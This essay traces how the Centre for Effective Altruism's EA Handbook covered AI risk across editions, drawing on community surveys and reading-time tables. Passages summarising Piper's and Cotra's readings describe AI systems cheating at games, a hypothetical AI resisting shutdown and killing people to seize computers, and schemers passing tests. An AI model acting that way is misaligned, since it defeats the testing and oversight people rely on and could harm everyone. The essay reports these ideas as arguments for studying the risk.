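AI has become much more popular among ordinary respondents since 2018. In the 2022 survey, global poverty and AI risk had the highest ratings, closely followed by biosecurity, as Jamie E and Moss reported in *EA Survey* (2024). Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarised the most recent results for Rethink Priorities, from the 2024 survey, in which about 1,850 people rated causes. Around 70 per cent considered AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about as many did so for global health and poverty. AI was a top priority for 35 per cent and global health for 30 per cent. The 35 per cent is not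 comparable with the earlier 16 per cent, because respondents in 2024 could rate several causes as top priorities.

Respondents also divided the movement's resources between broad groups of causes, the same breakdown that CEA had estimated in 2022. The table compares their answers with the earlier measures.

| Measure | AI or the far future | Poverty, health and other near-term human causes | Animals |
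|---|---|---|---|
| Survey cited in 2018: top cause of non-profit employees | 11.26% (AI only) | 44.22% | 6.46% |
| Headcount of 2018 | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| Fourth edition: share of the content on causes | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2024 survey: resources, all respondents | 35.0% | 36.6% | 24.3% |
| 2024 survey: resources, highly engaged respondents | 38.9% | 29.6% | 26.1% |

Highly engaged respondents did favour longtermist causes more strongly, as CEA said, but they gave those causes 38.9 per cent of resources, well short of 60. If the Handbook divided its content on causes as these respondents divided resources, the far future would get about 41 per cent, near-term human causes 31 and animals 28. Animals would gain nearly as much space as human causes, although the 2018 dispute was mostly about AI and poverty.

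CEA could still defend its estimate. The survey counted people as highly engaged if they rated their own engagement as considerable or high, which may be a broader group than CEA had in mind. Opinion may also have shifted between 2022 and 2024, and the survey did not separate out founders or experts on cause prioritisation. One reader wondered whether people who expect an AI catastrophe within ten years might count AI as a near-term cause, which would make the longtermist share too low. There is little sign of this, since respondents who rated AI highly gave longtermist causes almost twice as much as others did. The figures don't refute CEA's estimate for 2022, but CEA would need better evidence to keep using it.

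### The principles-first position

CEA's current leadership puts less weight on whose priorities count. In *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, Robinson (2024), then the new chief executive, wrote that effective altruism "is not AI safety" and is not longtermism either. CEA would mainly promote four principles: caring about how many are helped, seeking the truth rather than defending one's own ideas, impartiality, and recognising trade-offs. He argued that people who share these principles can change their priorities as the world changes, whereas a community devoted purely to AI safety might be worse at noticing the next problem. He gave himself as an example. For years a friend failed to interest him in AI safety, which Robinson saw as a delusion of privileged technologists. He took it seriously only after working at Open Philanthropy, among people who shared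 his values but disagreed with him about causes.

A principles-first organisation still has to choose examples and speakers. On the three main stages of CEA's EA Global conferences in 2023, a third of the content cut across causes. Of the rest, 64 per cent was about existential risk, 21 per cent about global health and development, and 15 per cent about animal welfare. Robinson acknowledged that AI safety had received more attention than other areas and expected this to continue, though he sometimes worried that it "can go too far".

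He named three influences on these choices: the opinions of CEA's staff, its funders, and people who have thought a lot about cause prioritisation. The reasons given for the fourth edition's split had not included funders. Most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned mainly with risks from emerging technologies, and Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that money on a conference purely about animal welfare. He was ambivalent about the experts. Surveys at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people in key roles, could justify more emphasis on existential risk, which would then affect who was invited to the next meeting and answered the next survey. This would add a feedback loop to the selection bias Linch described. Robinson thought CEA did not need to decide how much weight to give the experts, because all three influences pointed towards existential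 risk. Their agreement is less reassuring if the funders, staff and experts have shaped one another's views.

Robinson rejected the idea that CEA should mirror community surveys. He argued that respondents have not all thought equally hard about causes, and that CEA exists to improve the world, with the community as its "team, not its customers". One commenter asked whether he would give the community's views some weight if they were weighted by how much each respondent had thought about the question. Another found the principles vague and saw little reason to expect CEA to improve where it had fallen short, because it had professed the same principles for years.

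CEA has kept to this position since. In *Stewardship*, Robinson and Howie (2025) described it as an alternative to "becoming an AI org" and wrote that CEA exists "to serve the world, not the EA community". When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards AI in 2025, CEA's chief of staff wrote that CEA's approach "remains the same today". CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) called the recommitment to principles the first major strategic decision of Robinson's tenure. Outside the movement, effective altruism is still associated with AI, and AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (November 2026) described accusations of "cult-like behavior and alarmism".

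## How the AI readings were revised, and whether that met the criticism

After CEA gave up on revising the 2018 book, Gertler started over. In his 2019 post *EA Handbook 3.0*, he asked Forum users for material from anywhere, including videos, books and occasional tweets, so the new edition would not depend on CEA's own content and events. He planned to combine excerpts from many articles with short explanations of his own. His list of topics put AI under helping people in the long term, and he noted that this category "isn't just AI". One user suggested a 2017 conference talk on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. CEA later included a talk with almost the same title in the Handbook's AI chapter.

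In May 2020 CEA released a first section, "Motivation", as a trial, which hardly touched on existential risk. One reader wanted more essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, including one about the possibility that humanity simply fails. Gertler was reluctant, partly because of the essay's atheism. He wrote that because the Handbook carried CEA's name, some readers would see anything in it as an important part of effective altruism, no matter how many disclaimers CEA added. The critics of 2018 had worried about the Handbook's AI content for the same reason.

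Gertler had expected to cover cause prioritisation next. Instead, CEA asked him to turn the curriculum of its introductory fellowship into the Handbook. He made many changes to the curriculum. The resulting Handbook had eight sequences, or ordered sets of Forum posts, each with a few essential readings, some further readings and a longer list called "More to explore".

A dozen test readers commented on the drafts, and each section had at least three of them. Gertler also wrote to four people who knew global development or animal welfare well, including Plant and Sella Nevo. Two sent useful comments, one was too busy, and one seemed interested but sent nothing. He later wished he had written to more people, but said he had been busy and this was one project among many.

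This was more outside advice than Dalton had sought before the 2018 release, but it was still little for a book meant to introduce a movement. The test readers could not make up for that, since each saw only a fraction of the material. A critic on the Forum suggested that CEA could have paid members of Facebook groups on poverty and animals to judge whether the Handbook presented their causes properly. Gertler broadly agreed, but would have preferred to ask them what to add.

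### The AI readings in "Emerging Technologies"

Part 6, "Emerging Technologies", covered both AI and biotechnology. Its essential readings were Kelsey Piper's article "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity", Open Philanthropy's "Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and a piece on catastrophic biological risks. The further readings on AI were an interview with Christiano about his alignment work at OpenAI, a talk by Allan Dafoe on AI and international politics, and an article on AI governance.

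Readers could also follow Ord's book *The Precipice*, which CEA sent out free. They would read its fifth chapter up to page 138, where the section on AI begins, and then switch to Piper's magazine-style article. That article was their only required reading on AI. Ord's section and the other material on the subject were optional.

Piper wrote for *Vox* in December 2018, for a general audience. She starts from the fact that AI systems pursue the goal people specify, which may differ from the one they intended. Systems that play games already find ways to score points by cheating. A far more capable system could do the same with far worse results, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once someone has switched the system off. In one of her scenarios, people ask an AI to estimate a number with high confidence. It works out that it could be more confident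 if it had all the world's computers, and kills everyone to use them. It does this without malice, because its goal leaves out everything else people care about. The example assumes that a very capable system would pursue one goal relentlessly, which sceptics dispute.

Open Philanthropy's essay argues more generally that what Dewey called transformative AI is a serious possibility. Its estimate is much the same as the one in his talk, a chance of at least 10 per cent within twenty years. It covers the risks of misuse as well as accidents, and depends less than Piper's article on any one story of how things go wrong. But Open Philanthropy wrote it to explain its own interest in AI as a funder, so it has the same gap as Dewey's talk for someone still choosing between causes.

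None of the three AI articles from 2018 was among the essential or further readings. Piper's article also dealt with the complaint that lightly edited transcripts made poor reading. One of the eight sequences had two essential readings on AI, so Gertler had largely met the objection that AI dominated the book. The dispute that followed was mostly about longtermism as a whole.

### Counting the third edition

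In the 2022 Forum discussion where Dalton proposed surveying experts, Plant wrote that five of the fellowship's eight sections were about causes and that three of those five were longtermist. He had also found no critiques of longtermism, even in the week about what the movement might be missing.

The three longtermist sections are clearly "Longtermism", "Existential Risk" and "Emerging Technologies". Plant did not name the other two, but they were presumably "Expanding Our Compassion", which focuses on animals, and "Differences in Impact". It is doubtful whether "Differences in Impact" should count as a cause section. *Part 2* featured GiveWell and had an essential reading on cost-effectiveness in global health, but its other essential readings, Yudkowsky's "Scope Insensitivity" and Cotton-Barratt's "Prospecting for Gold", are about how to think. If the section counts as method, three of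 the four cause sections, or 75 per cent, were longtermist. Dalton said in the same discussion that CEA was aiming for about 70 to 80 per cent, so the lean was deliberate by then, although CEA had not announced it to readers.

Gertler classed the first three of the eight sections as near-term, because most of their examples were about people or animals alive now. He classed four as longtermist, including the last one, on careers, which linked mostly to 80,000 Hours, and the section of critiques as neutral. He admitted that the required readings covered AI and biosecurity in more detail than animals or global development, but thought this imbalance was minor compared with that of 2018. The 2018 edition had also spent much of its only essay on global health giving reasons to work on something else, and he pointed out that the new edition did not.

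The critic who had raised the idea of paid reviewers objected to the label "near-term". The critic thought much of the essential reading in the first three sections was about triage, moral progress or impartiality, which matter for any cause, while the essential readings on the long term all argued for longtermist work. Gertler replied that the examples mattered more than the topic. "Can one person make a difference?" is about two doctors and Petrov, and measures their impact by the lives they saved. In the two fellowships he led, participants talked almost only about near-term causes for the first three weeks.

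The reading lists mostly support the critic. The essential readings in *Part 1* of the EA Handbook were a talk by Ajeya Cotra on how she came to effective altruism and two pieces about people who saved millions of lives. These would give a newcomer the impression that the movement cares about people alive today, as Gertler said, but none of them explained why someone might work on malaria now. He conceded that the lack of detailed pieces on causes like malaria or vitamin supplements was "a real gap". By contrast, *Part 4* required the opening of *The Precipice*, an introduction to longtermism and "The Case for Strong Longtermism". The critic made one mistake, treating Holly Elmore's essay on triage as essential when the Handbook listed it under further reading, but this does not undermine the criticism.

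Gertler and the critic did agree that essential readings carry much more weight than optional ones. This matters for Plant's other complaint, because most of the third edition's material arguing against longtermism was optional.

The exception was "Pascal's Mugging", an essential reading in *Part 7*. In this thought experiment, an unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomically large reward in return for the victim's wallet. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but a large enough reward, multiplied by the tiny probability of receiving it, is still worth more than the wallet. The same arithmetic can make a tiny reduction in extinction risk look better than any ordinary good deed. Gertler said he had never seen the problem discussed in a near-term context. The critic thought it was relevant to longtermism but not specific to it, and noted that nothing in the section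 dealt with the most common objection, that influencing the far future is extremely hard. Gertler assumed this was correct and thought CEA should add something. He had not noticed the gap because both his groups had raised the objection unprompted.

Plant's "anywhere" was too strong for the Handbook, though perhaps not for the curriculum he had seen about a year earlier. The further readings on longtermism included "Are we living at the most influential time in history?", which questions whether the present offers unusual leverage, and Hilary Greaves's talk "Evidence, cluelessness, and the long term". Greaves argues that we can measure what a bed net does this year but have little idea of its effects over centuries, which may be much larger. This is a problem for near-term causes too, and one possible response is to look for actions aimed directly at the far future. Neither piece is the plain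 case against longtermism that Plant had in mind. But when Dalton asked for suggestions, Plant could not think of a strong, readable and fully written-up critique either. Another commenter thought "Why I am probably not a longtermist" was by far the best of Dalton's candidates for beginners.

The critic first said that the third edition repeated the second's mistake, and was arguably worse because the 2018 book by then at least carried a notice that CEA had chosen the contents. After learning of Gertler's four emails, the critic said the process was better than they had realised, but still short of what CEA should have done after 2018.

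### From "Smarter than us" to the present chapter

CEA was already working on another version. Dalton and Lizka Vaintrob revised the old curriculum with help from group organisers and facilitators. CEA reported that they then showed it to about 15 people from all the major causes, including critics of earlier editions. Feedback from the experts and critics it consulted was "generally positive". CEA had done roughly what the commenters of 2018 had asked for.

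In the new edition, CEA moved biosecurity into the chapter on existential risk, which left AI with a chapter of its own, *6. Smarter than us*. It also put existential risk before longtermism, so that newcomers read about the danger of a man-made pandemic before they met the argument from future generations. This improved on the 2018 edition, which had relied heavily on the far future to make the case for AI.

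The chapter kept Piper's article and followed it with "Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", in which Cotra explains why ordinary training might produce systems with the wrong aims. She compares the people training an AI to a child who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can only judge candidates by how they behave in tests, and a flatterer or a schemer may do as well on them as an honest person. The chapter also had readings on strategy, s-risks and Bayes' rule, a formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. CEA included Bayes' rule because it helps with difficult questions in general.

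On 30 August 2023 CEA asked for public input on the next version through an anonymous survey open until 8 September. It estimated that thousands of people used the Handbook each year. Its staff also interviewed facilitators and earlier authors, consulted experts, and looked at how long readers spent on each part. The changes were smaller than the staff had expected. Most people were fairly happy with the content, and the complaints sometimes contradicted each other. Some outdated material was hard to replace with anything that would last, such as a reading on the American executive order on AI or the EU's AI Act. CEA wasn't sure every decision was right and thought another editor might have changed more.

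It was right at least about the executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But the difficulty is mainly with laws. Articles on how AI systems work or what they can now do also go out of date, but CEA could replace them every year or two.

The AI chapter, now called *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*, still opens with Piper's article. CEA added Max Roser's 2023 article for Our World in Data on when experts expect powerful AI, and *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), a paper that takes ten minutes to read. The paper has 24 authors, including some of the best-known researchers in the field, and covers more than Piper's article does. Bengio and colleagues discuss damage to society at large, deliberate misuse, and the danger that people permanently lose control of autonomous systems, and they propose priorities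 for research and government. An overview of AI governance and a section of an 80,000 Hours article cover what people can do. The talk on s-risks remains.

CEA dropped the readings on Bayes' rule from the chapter and moved Cotra's essay to the optional list, where Open Philanthropy's essay had also gone. The required readings therefore no longer include a piece devoted to why training might go wrong. That makes the chapter easier for beginners but leaves out one of the steps in the argument that they are most likely to doubt.

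The optional list, *The development of artificial intelligence*, also has seven criticisms of worries about AI risk. They range from a two-minute summary to the 41-minute "Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case" and add up to 115 minutes. This is a serious collection, and the 2018 book had nothing like it. But the critic's 2022 point still applies, because all seven are optional. Someone who does only the chapter's required reading gets the case for taking AI risk seriously and no piece arguing against it. Chapter 7 then asks readers to reflect on their doubts about everything so far.

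The criticism of how the Handbook treated global poverty had more effect on the required reading. In 2022 the critic suggested GiveWell's "Giving 101" guide, and Gertler offered to pass suggestions on to CEA. The guide is now in *2. Differences in impact*, along with Our World in Data's page on global health.

### How much reading time AI takes

CEA published estimated reading times for the fourth edition in 2022. *The Introduction to Effective Altruism Handbook*, the Handbook's front page on the Forum, had its own figures in May 2026. The chapters about causes are 2 to 6.

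| Chapter and main subject | Minutes in 2022 | Share | Minutes in May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Global poverty | 84 | 17% | 130 | 32% |
| 3. Animals | 113 | 22% | 67 | 16% |
| 4. Existential risk and pandemics | 132 | 26% | 49 | 12% |
| 5. Longtermism and the future | 59 | 12% | 67 | 16% |
| 6. AI | 115 | 23% | 96 | 23% |
| Total | 503 | | 409 | |

AI's share barely changed, from 22.9 to 23.5 per cent. Chapters 4 to 6 together fell from 306 minutes to 212, or from 61 per cent of the total to 52. All of that fall came from chapter 4. Coverage of poverty grew a great deal, but part of the increase is general material on comparing problems, which CEA moved into chapter 2. Coverage of animals shrank, which nobody in the dispute had asked for.

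AI's share may have grown even though the figure looks steady, because the old chapter's 115 minutes probably included the readings on Bayes' rule. If those took 20 minutes, for example, AI itself had 95 minutes in 2022, or 19 per cent, and its share has since risen by nearly five percentage points.

CEA and the Forum may also have measured reading times differently. The Forum's page for Piper's article, the EA Handbook's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2020), only links to *Vox* and shows a reading time of one minute. If the 2026 totals include such figures, they are too low for every chapter that relies on links, and the drop from 61 to 52 per cent could partly reflect the difference in measurement.

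AI's share has very probably fallen since 2018, given that it then had three articles to poverty's one, but the figures of 45.7 per cent for 2018 and 23 per cent now can't show by how much, because they were calculated differently. The 2018 figure counts pages, and the commenter left out the pieces on method. The newer figure counts minutes, and the chapters on causes now contain a good deal of method, such as rough estimation and forecasting, which makes AI's share look smaller. The minutes also cover selected passages from longer works, while the page count covered whole articles.

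### Where events have overtaken the readings

Carey's note refers to a 2025 edition, but the reading lists show little sign of one. In June 2026 the AI chapter still opened with the claim that transformative AI "may well be developed this century", in the same sentence CEA had used for "Smarter than us".

Piper's argument has aged better than most writing about AI from 2018 because it doesn't depend on any particular system, but her picture of the technology is out of date. Bengio and colleagues showed how fast AI had advanced by starting with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could not reliably count to ten. Piper's article predates that model. A newcomer who starts with her article will find dangerous AI presented as hypothetical, though they have probably used a system far more capable than any she could describe.

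Newer material was easy to find. 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) included MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", and "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. It also included Ege Erdil's argument that transformative AI is still decades away, so CEA could have updated the chapter without making it more alarming. None of these is required reading in the chapter. In July 2025 a reader posted a link to an 80,000 Hours video about "AI 2027" in the comments on the optional reading list, *More to explore on 'Risks from Artificial Intelligence'*.
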